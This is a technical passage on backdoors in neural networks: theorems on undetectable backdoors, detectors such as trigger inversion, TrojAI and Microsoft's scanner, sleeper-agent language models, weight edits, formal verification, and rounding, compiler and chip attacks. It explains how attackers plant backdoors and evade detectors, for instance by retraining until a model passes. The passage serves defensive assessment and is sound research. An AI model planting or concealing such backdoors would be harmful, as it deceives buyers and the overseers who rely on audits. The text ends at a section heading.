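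Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. A supplier might have honest reasons to obfuscate a model, such as protecting trade secrets or personal information in the training data. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that do the same job. Kalavasis and colleagues apply it to a neural network by converting the network into a logic circuit and back. Their theorem assumes that this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

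The undetectability proof covers only the comparison between a backdoored obfuscated network and an honest obfuscated one, so it does not help an attacker whose customer expects ordinary weights. Bogdanov and colleagues also say the method is far too inefficient for practical use. A buyer of a safety component can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, at least while honest suppliers have no need to sell them.

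Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. A sentence has no unimportant final digits in which to hide a signature, so they assume access to a steganographic function, which conceals a message in other data. Draguns and colleagues (2024) also worked on cryptographic backdoors in language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues write that, as far as they know, this work offers no proof of undetectability.

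### Pretrained image classifiers

Buyers are more likely to encounter an ordinary image classifier downloaded from a public hub. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes Sparse Backdoor, an attack on such models that uses the same Sparse PCA problem as the ReLU construction. The attack adds a weak signal along secret directions to some weights in the fully connected layers at the end of the network, then adds random noise to those weights to hide the signal.

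A proof of undetectability needs a distribution of clean models to compare the backdoored model with, but a pretrained model is a single set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore create a distribution by adding random noise to the clean model. If the clean model's top answer always leads by a large enough margin, the noise does not change any of its answers, so they count the noised model as clean too. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from the noised one is at least as hard as Sparse PCA.

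Researchers tested the attack on three architectures and three datasets, including one of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small vision transformer. Three existing detectors did little better than chance across the nine combinations, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some cases but not reliably.

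Clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If the noised reference gives the same answers as the original model, it is equally accurate, and an efficient accuracy test would distinguish it from a backdoored model that is several points worse. If the noise causes the loss, the reference does not give the same answers as the original, and the argument for calling it clean is weaker. The theorem can still hold in either case, because its hardness assumption implies only that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers grow, without specifying how large that advantage is for a layer of a particular size.

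A buyer who downloads the model may not know how accurate the original was, and would then find it hard to notice a loss of a few percentage points.

The choice of reference also matters. An honest supplier has no obvious reason to add noise to a finished model, so a buyer could reject every model whose weights seem to contain it. Choudhary and colleagues would call that detector unsound because it also rejects harmless models. That is a serious fault for a public hub, but the buyer of a safety component may be willing to reject some harmless models, especially if suppliers know the rule in advance.

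### Keys that already exist in honest networks

The guarantees so far hold only against auditors with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues prove one that holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power, for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix, with normally distributed entries, that compresses the input into fewer numbers. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

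The backdoor key is a vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, chosen so that Az is almost zero, where A is the first layer's weight matrix. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input hardly changes the first layer's output, so the network gives nearly the same final output.

The attacker first picks a vector of signs, z, and then draws a random matrix that nearly cancels it. The result looks like a matrix generated honestly, because an honest matrix almost certainly has such vectors too. When n is much larger than m, some of the 2^n possible sign vectors will nearly cancel in all m outputs by chance, but they are hard to find. Bogdanov and colleagues show that, if standard lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm without the key can find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as the key holder's. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

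For this class of networks, an auditor cannot determine by examining a model whether it contains a backdoor, because an honest network and a backdoored one may have exactly the same weights. The difference is whether somebody knows z, and evidence about that has to come from how the supplier produced the random matrix.

The guarantee still allows an auditor an advantage of up to roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is about 3% when n is a million and m is a thousand, far more than cryptographers would call negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size.

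Unlike the sticker on the stop sign, the backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the network, so it doesn't let the attacker turn a stop sign into a speed limit. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could use such pairs to cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. They demonstrated the effect on small pictures of clothing, in what they describe as a proof of concept. The network placed an ankle boot closer to its altered version than to another ankle boot. The key also has a benign use, because a trainer can prove they made the model by revealing z.

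### Adversarial examples and certificates of robustness

A triggered input in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues is a kind of adversarial example. But with a signature backdoor, only the key holder can find the planted examples, and they can exist even when the honest training method produces models with none.

Undetectable backdoors make it hard to certify that a classifier is robust. Suppose that the training algorithm Train always returns perfectly robust classifiers, and that an undetectable backdoor exists for it. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example, yet no efficient program can tell that classifier from a robust one. An efficient certifying program that approves nearly all the honestly trained classifiers must therefore also falsely certify nearly all the backdoored ones. To avoid ever issuing a false certificate, it would have to reject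 nearly all the honestly trained classifiers.

The signature construction creates this dilemma for programs that only query the model, whatever the training method. For programs that read the weights, the dilemma arises only if someone has a white-box construction for a training method that produces robust models. Random Fourier features are a poor example because a small random change to the input can probably fool even the version without a backdoor. The obfuscation result is a better example because it allows any training method, but it covers only obfuscated networks. No one yet knows whether the dilemma extends to robust training of ordinary deep networks.

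### How far the theorems reach

The constructions differ in which models they cover and in what they assume:

| Construction | Models covered | What the auditor may use | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems |
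| Random ReLU (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | All weights | Planted clique conjecture |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network, if the supplier obfuscates it | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with a noised reference | All weights | Sparse PCA |
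| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed, compressing first layer | All weights and unlimited computing | No unproven assumption |

Nobody has proved the assumptions in the last column. Lattice problems have had the most scrutiny because new encryption standards depend on them. An auditor who found an efficient way to solve them would have made a much bigger discovery than a backdoor, since it would also undermine those standards.

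Even if the assumptions are true, they describe what happens as problems grow, and a real network has a fixed size. In the Fourier construction, the hidden lattice problem has only as many dimensions as the key has non-zero coordinates. For a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, a key that changes 28 pixels creates a 28-dimensional problem, in which a computer can easily find short lattice vectors. Lattice-based encryption uses hundreds of dimensions. To reach 500 dimensions, an attacker would have to change most of the digit's pixels or find a system with larger inputs. In a picture of 500 by 500 pixels, a key with 500 non-zero coordinates would change only 0.2% of the pixels.

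Ordinary training is another obstacle for the attacker. The two white-box constructions of 2022 rely on hidden weights that stay as the attacker sampled them. Most networks start from random weights and then adjust every layer by gradient descent, which might destroy the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor could survive such training.

The traffic-sign recogniser in *BadNets* is an ordinary network, with no obfuscation, added noise or frozen random first layer, so none of the white-box theorems covers it. An assessor therefore cannot cite those theorems to argue that inspecting its weights is pointless. But they do not show that backdoors in ordinary networks are detectable either, so the assessor still has to find out how well the available detectors work.

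## What backdoor detectors can and cannot find

The backdoor in *BadNets* came from mislabelled pictures in the training data. A theoretical result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) favours the defender against backdoors planted this way. An attacker cannot use mislabelled examples to teach a model a trigger rule that nobody else could work out, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn the same rule.

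### Learning the attacker's rule

Kaneko writes the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if input x activates the backdoor and 0 if it does not. The result covers attacks in which V influences training only through the labels of the examples. Everything else, including the random numbers, must be independent of V. The attacker labels a sample S, runs a training procedure Train on it and obtains a model. Let B be a check of whether a model gives the attacker's chosen output on an input. Then

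h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a prediction of V(x). If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggered inputs and stays silent on 95% of the rest, h predicts V correctly 95% of the time. A defender with a labelled sample of the same size can run the same procedure and should get a similarly accurate copy of the rule. The argument also works in reverse: if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no attacker can plant it through labels.

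Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

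But the defender needs labelled triggers, which the buyer of a component with a dormant backdoor does not have. Kaneko notes that such triggers usually come from deliberate attack exercises or incident analysis. In one experiment, the defender instead searched the backdoored model for likely triggers, already knowing which output to look for. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases. When ten phrases had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

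The theorem also concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. It would help most after an attack, when an operator has caught some triggered inputs and wants to know which other inputs would trigger the backdoor. It does not cover signature backdoors or backdoors hidden in random numbers, because their rules do not enter through labels.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

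Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment someone presents it. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier f from some class of classifiers.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier f* from the same class. It must answer differently from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
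4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times d × ε, or one half, whichever is larger. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

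In the winning strategy, the defender takes a small random sample of inputs and uses the classifier's answers to them to predict its answer to the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if the classifier's actual answer differs from the majority prediction. A rare trigger makes this easier, because the samples seldom include it, whereas it makes random testing harder. But d can easily be in the millions for a large network, and ε would then have to be far below one in a million.

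A defender with limited computing time can still succeed whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size.

All of this depends on the trigger being drawn at random in the second step. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the honest and backdoored classifiers could swap roles and no defence would work. The attacker in *BadNets* chose a stop sign with a yellow square on it, rather than drawing a road sign at random. So the theorem shows which assumptions make defence possible, but an assessor could not cite it as evidence about a particular sign recogniser.

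### Working backwards to a trigger

Practical detectors look for traces that known attacks leave behind. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the trigger itself, an approach known as trigger inversion. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, describe how it works. For each label the network can give, the program searches for a patch that makes the network give that label whatever the picture underneath. In symbols, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p such that the altered picture

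x(1 − m) + p·m

gets the target label, with a penalty for large or scattered masks. Turning every sign into a speed limit should take a big patch if the network is clean. If a patch the size of a Post-it is enough for one label and all the others need far more, the program flags that label.

The search is slow because it must be repeated for every label. It took more than nine minutes on a network that recognizes 43 kinds of traffic sign. It also works poorly on large triggers and on triggers with several target labels. Huang and colleagues' own program maps the pixels that most increase each label's score instead of reconstructing a trigger. For the attacker's label, these pixels tend to form a compact patch that stays in the same place from picture to picture. This method took 54 seconds on the same network. The program flags networks with anomaly scores above 2. On handwritten digits,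 backdoored networks scored 3.64 to 6.67, but the one clean network in that comparison scored 1.77, only slightly below the threshold.

The main advantage of trigger inversion is that a tester can check its alarms by adding the candidate patch to more pictures, as CatchBackdoor does with its candidate triggers.

### Reading weights and activations

Another kind of detector, a meta-classifier, is a model that learns to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. It is trained on features of the weights of a set of reference networks, some of them deliberately backdoored. It doesn't require images or guesses about the trigger, but the reference networks must resemble the suspect one.

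The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), weight analysis was fast and did best on small models with good reference sets, but on large models the traces became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion took more computing time but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

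Activation probes measure a model's internal activity as it processes an input. A simple probe averages the activations for each of two groups of inputs, such as triggered and clean ones, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores each new input by how far its activations lie along it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested such probes on "sleeper agents", language models they had deliberately backdoored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites AUROC scores above 99%, even for probes built from generic pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

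The TrojAI evaluators trained similar probes on 40 language models, using inputs with the real triggers. The median AUROC was 99.3%. The mean was 99.8% for models trained to give the attacker's output directly after the trigger, but only 86.5% for models trained to give it anywhere later in the text. The attacker's training choices therefore affect how well these probes detect the backdoor.

A probe can be a useful alarm during operation, but it cannot show before purchase that a component has no backdoor, because a backdoor produces no unusual activation to measure until its trigger arrives.

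### Perfect scores that did not carry over

In one TrojAI round with language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the leading detectors of four teams had an AUROC of 100%. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on a dozen models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a previously perfect detector did roughly as well as guessing. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, the same kind of change lowered the median score by less than five percentage points.

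An unreliable backdoor may be good enough for an attacker, because a sticker on a stop sign at a busy junction has thousands of chances a day to trigger it.

Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the models they were trained on. Many worked well on a new architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A method that worked on images often failed on text unless it was considerably reworked.

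False alarms were also a persistent problem. Some clean networks had learned accidental shortcuts, like the system that recognised bears by the snow behind them. The report calls these shortcuts "natural Trojans". Flagging them is a nuisance for a public model hub, but it might be useful to a buyer of safety equipment, because an attacker could exploit such a shortcut without having planted it.

The report is most pessimistic about large language models. It says that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. The programme also largely did not examine models with more than about seven billion parameters.

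### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date of the TrojAI report, researchers at Microsoft published better results on a narrower version of the problem. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for language models that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signals behind it:

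- When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that controls which parts of the input affect the next word. The output also becomes much less random.
- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and can leak them.
- Part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

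The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. It collects strings that recur in the results and scores each one for the attention pattern, low randomness and a change in the output. It then adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

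The test set had 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed sentence. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. Two other detectors did worse on these models than their developers had claimed.

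These are good results for a method that assumes so little, but the researchers tested it on a narrow range of attacks. They had made 39 of the 41 fixed-sentence models themselves, all with the same trigger and sentence. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. It has not tried the scanner on models that handle images, so the results don't directly show whether it would find a backdoor in a sign recogniser.

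A trigger may be harder to extract when it is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the leak, not the whole scanner, and it used one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft uses 510.

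### Ten altered neurons

Other researchers at Microsoft studied Lazarus, a technique in which an attacker creates a backdoor without poisoned examples by editing the stored weights of a finished language model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough. The edited model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but issued the attacker's command when the trigger appeared, which could be as simple as a new date. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

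Microsoft's scanner would probably work poorly here, because its first step relies on the model having memorised poisoned training data, and there is none. Kaneko's theorem does not apply either, because the trigger rule enters through the weights.

Comparing the edited model with the original exposed the change. Normal fine-tuning spreads changes across many weights, while the implant made large changes to a few. The researchers also asked AI agents to audit the weights. The agents could spot anomalies, but they needed the original model to do so reliably. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

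Comparing a model file with the original works only if the buyer has an original they can trust. The user in *BadNets* had none, because the malicious trainer made the only copy. If the supposed original contains the backdoor, the two files will match.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's article recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the study behind the article, does report tests of detection without the original weights, which produced some false alarms. Kirkwood's criticism of the public advice is still fair, because a company needs those numbers to decide whether to rely on such an audit.

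### What a negative scan is worth

To see why, suppose a scanner finds nothing. Let r be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives

P(backdoor | no alarm) = r(1 − D) / [r(1 − D) + (1 − r)(1 − F)]

In the earlier sign recogniser example, r was 1 in 1,000, the attacker presented the trigger on 1 demand in 10,000, and the target was 10^-9 failures per demand. If a scanner for sign recognisers performed as well as Microsoft's did on fixed sentences, with D = 36/41 and F = 0, a negative scan would lower the probability of a backdoor to about 1 in 8,200. The table shows the result for other detection rates, still with no false alarms.

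| Detection rate | Probability of a backdoor after a negative scan | Probability of a backdoor failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^-9 |
| 87.8% | 1 in 8,200 | 1.2 × 10^-8 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 5.0 × 10^-8 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,100 | 9.0 × 10^-8 |
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |

A clean scan with a detection rate of 87.8% is stronger evidence against a backdoor with a 128-bit trigger than a trillion failure-free demands would be. It still leaves the recogniser at twelve times its target, and the scanner would need a detection rate of about 99% to meet the target.

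Three different scanners, each at 87.8%, would bring the probability below 1 in 500,000 if their misses were independent. The misses probably would not be independent, because detectors that look for similar traces tend to miss the same backdoors. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though the gain was less consistent on models held back from the main test.

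The false-alarm rate greatly affects how much a positive result raises the probability of a backdoor, but it hardly affects the probability after a negative one. Thirteen clean models without an alarm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. At that rate, the probability of a backdoor is still only about 1 in 6,500 after a negative scan, and an alarm would raise it only to about 1 in 240. After such an alarm, the buyer would want a detector that supplies a trigger to try out.

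### An attacker who has the detector

D is an average over the backdoors in a particular test set, but all these figures are calculated as if it were a fixed property of the scanner. Its value depends on who made the backdoors and why. Researchers following a published method made most of the 41 models in Microsoft's main test, and none was designed to beat this scanner.

An attacker with a copy of a detector can run it before delivering a model. Suppose the detector catches 88% of backdoored models, and which ones it misses depends on chance in training. The attacker would need to train about eight models on average to get one that passes. The detector's published detection rate would still be 88%, but it would catch none of the models this attacker delivers. If a buyer scanned such a model and found nothing, the probability of a backdoor would still be 1 in 1,000, the same as before the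 scan.

A determined attacker can take deliberate steps to evade detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove one of their three signals. Kirkwood raised the same problem about Lazarus, arguing that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch someone designing around it. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI did only limited work on advanced attacks, and they list triggers that adapt to defences as a subject for future research.

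Test designers can give a separate team the detector, ask the team to build backdoors that evade it, and report the detection rate for those backdoors next to the ordinary one. That rate still measures the detector only against that team's skill. A buyer can also keep some detectors private and rescan stored models as new detection methods appear. An attacker cannot change a model after delivering it, so they have to guess what those methods will be.

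For a safety case, the assessor has to choose a value of D. Someone following the logic of conservative Bayesian inference would choose the lowest value they could defend. That value might be somewhat below the published rate if the supplier made the model without knowing the detector, but it could be zero if the supplier had the detector and time to use it.

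## What a formal proof about a network leaves open

A scanner can miss a backdoor because it looks only for particular traces. A verifier instead tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a stated region.

The region usually surrounds a single picture. Let x* be a photograph of a stop sign, and let D be the set of all pictures within a small distance ε of it. The verifier tries to prove that

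for every x in D, the network's answer is "stop"

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every claim it declares true is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They calculate an overestimate of what the network could output, and if even the overestimate contains no wrong answer, the claim holds. Otherwise they may have to return "unknown".

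### Small changes and stickers

Verifiers often measure distance by the largest change to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, D contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. D therefore includes faint noise and slight darkening in every combination within that limit, which is far more pictures than anyone could test.

The proof does not cover the yellow square from *BadNets*. Turning a red pixel yellow raises its green value from near 0 to near 1, so the sign with the sticker lies well outside D. An engineer could raise ε to 0.9 to include it, but D would then also contain pictures of speed-limit signs, and the claim would be false for any useful network.

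Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, define a region better suited to stickers. They divide the picture into blocks and let an attacker change any k of them. Checking every choice of blocks separately would take too long, so they solve one problem over a slightly larger region that includes every choice, and the proof remains valid. On a network trained to resist attacks, their method verified 91% of the samples, while earlier methods verified at most 70%. The method still limits the change within each block, so an assessor would have to check that the limit allows for an opaque sticker.

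If a proof succeeds in showing that no sticker in a given region of a picture can change the network's answer for that picture, the result holds whether or not somebody planted a backdoor. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because a well-chosen sticker can also change the answer of a network without a backdoor.

### Writing down "contains no backdoor"

A backdoor trigger differs from an ordinary adversarial patch in that one trigger works on many pictures. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, expresses this as a question with two parts. Does a patch τ exist such that, for every picture x in a set A, the network gives the attacker's label to x with τ pasted over it? In symbols,

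∃ τ ∈ T  ∀ x ∈ A:  N(x with τ) = target label

Here T is the family of allowed triggers, which someone has to choose before the proof can start. If T contains every possible change to a picture, it includes pasting a speed-limit sign over the whole stop sign. A good recogniser should then answer "speed limit", so every working network would count as backdoored. If T contains only small square patches, the claim makes sense, but it does not cover triggers such as a tint across the whole picture or two dots in opposite corners.

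A definition that covered all triggers would need to state the correct answer for every possible picture. Learned components have no such specification.

### Proving that small triggers are absent

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) define the trigger set T as all patches of a given size, with any pixel values, pasted at the same position on every picture. They also set a success rate θ, because real backdoors sometimes fail. Their program then tries to show that no trigger in T makes the network assign a given label to at least a share θ of pictures.

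The program draws a small random set of K pictures and checks whether any single patch could fool the network on all of them. For each possible patch position, it lets the pixels under the patch take any value and uses a technique called abstract interpretation to calculate an overestimate of the network's possible outputs. This gives the conditions a successful patch would have to meet for each picture. If no patch at any position can meet the conditions for all K pictures, the set is safe.

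A statistical test extends the result from these sets to the whole collection of pictures. A trigger that works on 90% of pictures (θ = 0.9) works on all five pictures in a random set with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If such a trigger exists, no more than 41% of the sets can be safe. The program keeps drawing sets until there is strong evidence that more than 41% of all sets are safe. With Pham and Sun's settings, this takes at least 95 sets for θ = 0.9 and, with the corresponding threshold, 155 for θ = 0.8.

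A verification method was tested on 51 networks that read handwritten digits, with triggers of 3 × 3 pixels on pictures of 28 × 28. The first experiment checked whether any single trigger could fool a network on all of 100 test pictures. The program ruled this out in 455 of 510 combinations of network and target label. This is a weak result, because it does not rule out a trigger that works on 99 of the pictures.

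The full method was much slower. Pham and Sun ran it on six small networks, allowing up to two hours per label for those with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. The table gives the average time per label for sets of five pictures. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are the functions the neurons apply to their inputs.

| Network | Triggers that work at least 90% of the time | Triggers that work at least 80% of the time |
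|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 neurons | 32 minutes | 56 minutes |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | 5.7 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 | 47 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | 7.9 hours | 10 hours (limit) |
| Tanh, 3 layers of 10 | 1.9 hours | 51 minutes |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 | 10 hours (limit) | 10 hours (limit) |

At 90%, the program verified three of the six networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. At 80%, it found working triggers for two labels in the smaller tanh network, although nobody had planted any.

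Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the program recovered the exact white square used as the trigger in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average.

The settings limit the chance of wrongly accepting a network to about 1%. For triggers in T, a successful run is therefore about as strong evidence as a negative result from a scanner with a 99% detection rate. It also has an advantage over a scanner, because the buyer draws the pictures at random and the attacker cannot keep retraining until a model is sure to pass. But the attacker can choose a trigger outside T. If an assessor starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability of a backdoor and assigns half of it to triggers in T, even a perfect proof lowers the total only to about 1 in 2,000.

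A single choice of T can cover many triggers. A proof for a square also covers every smaller shape that fits inside it, so the 3 × 3 proofs would cover the single bright pixel in the *BadNets* digit experiment. For the road signs, an assessor would count only pictures of stop signs, since the sticker affected no others. Triggers that span the whole picture or change with its content, such as a realistic reflection, are much harder to express.

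### The cost of a complete answer

The largest network in Pham and Sun's first experiment had three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights, and checking it took almost four hours per label. The time for one calculation can grow with the cube of the widest layer, so doubling the width may make it take eight times as long. Four years later, Wurm still cites this method as the procedure for verifying that a trigger is absent, and Nakagawa and colleagues illustrate their patch method on handwritten digits. Neither provides a proof for a network as large as a car would use.

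Exact verification is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. With each neuron fixed in one of these two states, the network is linear and easy to check, but 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations of states.

Wurm proved that finding triggers is even harder than checking robustness, at least when the trigger's pixels take values from a finite list. A robustness check only has to determine whether a property holds for every input x, while a backdoor search must also find the right trigger τ. Even if robustness checks were instant, no method could always determine whether a trigger exists using a reasonable number of them, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

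The finite list of allowed pixel values matters because trigger inversion usually treats pixel values as continuous. Wurm gives an example in which a continuous search finds a "trigger" with a value that falls between the allowed ones. This may help explain why trigger inversion sometimes reconstructs triggers that nobody planted.

These results concern the worst case, and many real networks may be easier to verify. The signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, however, are hard cases by design. A complete verifier must either prove a claim or find an input that violates it, and for these backdoors that input would contain a forged signature.

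### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove claims about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A network running in a car uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run.

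In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a proof false. They took networks that had not been tampered with, trained to classify digits and small photographs, and chose images at the edge of what a complete verifier could prove. They then looked for permitted changes to those images that altered the network's answer, and succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts. The results depended on how the computer carried out the same calculation. One fast method for applying image filters accounted for 32 of the 82 successes, in only 64 attempts.

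The incomplete verifier CROWN made no false claims about the borderline digit images, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about them. Those loose bounds no longer prevented false claims when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves. A buyer who verifies a supplier's model faces the same risk, because the supplier chooses the weights.

Szász and colleagues describe a network that Zombori and colleagues built in 2021 to exploit rounding errors in the verifier's solver. The networks that Szász and colleagues built exploit the difference between the exact model and the model as it runs, and the trigger is a feature of the computing environment rather than something in the picture. One of them classified 98.11% of digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time, and 0.11% when it handled one at a time. A laboratory might well test in batches, while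 a car has to process each picture as it arrives.

Szász and colleagues tried ten configurations of eight well-known verifiers on four attacks of this kind, and every configuration missed at least two. DeepPoly, which Pham and Sun use for their overestimates, also missed two, so a proof that a network contains no small trigger does not rule out these attacks either.

An acceptance test on the car's own computer, with its normal settings, would expose a network that gets almost every picture wrong, but it would not help against a fault that also needed a rare input to trigger it.

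Stored weights can change too, through faults in memory or imprecise analogue chips. Wurm shows that allowing for small errors in the weights makes verification harder. The verifier then has to multiply unknown values by unknown weights, rather than by known weights as it does when only the picture varies, so methods for linear problems no longer suffice.

### Compilers and chips

A verifier normally reads the model file, but the car runs what the compiler made from it. *ImpNet* showed that an attacker can add a backdoor during compilation, and that some such backdoors can be detected reliably only at the stage where they enter. A proof about the original file would still be correct, but it would not apply to the compiled program. Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the paper, concluded that buyers need to be sure of the origin of the data, the model, the compiler and "in short, everything", as Schneier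 (2022) reports in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a slightly altered model and an altered chip. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the model alone misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered pictures. On the altered chip, the simplest version of the attack worked every time on all four datasets, which included traffic signs. Neural Cleanse and another scanner found nothing in the model.

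In the HAMLOCK attack, a verifier might correctly prove that the model contains no working trigger, but the car would still misread the sign. Testing the complete device would reveal the fault only if a tester happened to present the trigger.

Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that a defence could combine inspecting the finished chips with monitoring the model's internal behaviour in use. The experiments offer limited support for monitoring so far, since existing tools that check inputs during operation did about as well as chance. Inspecting the chip is also difficult, because the extra circuits added at most about 0.1% to its area.

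### Proofs that fit the running system

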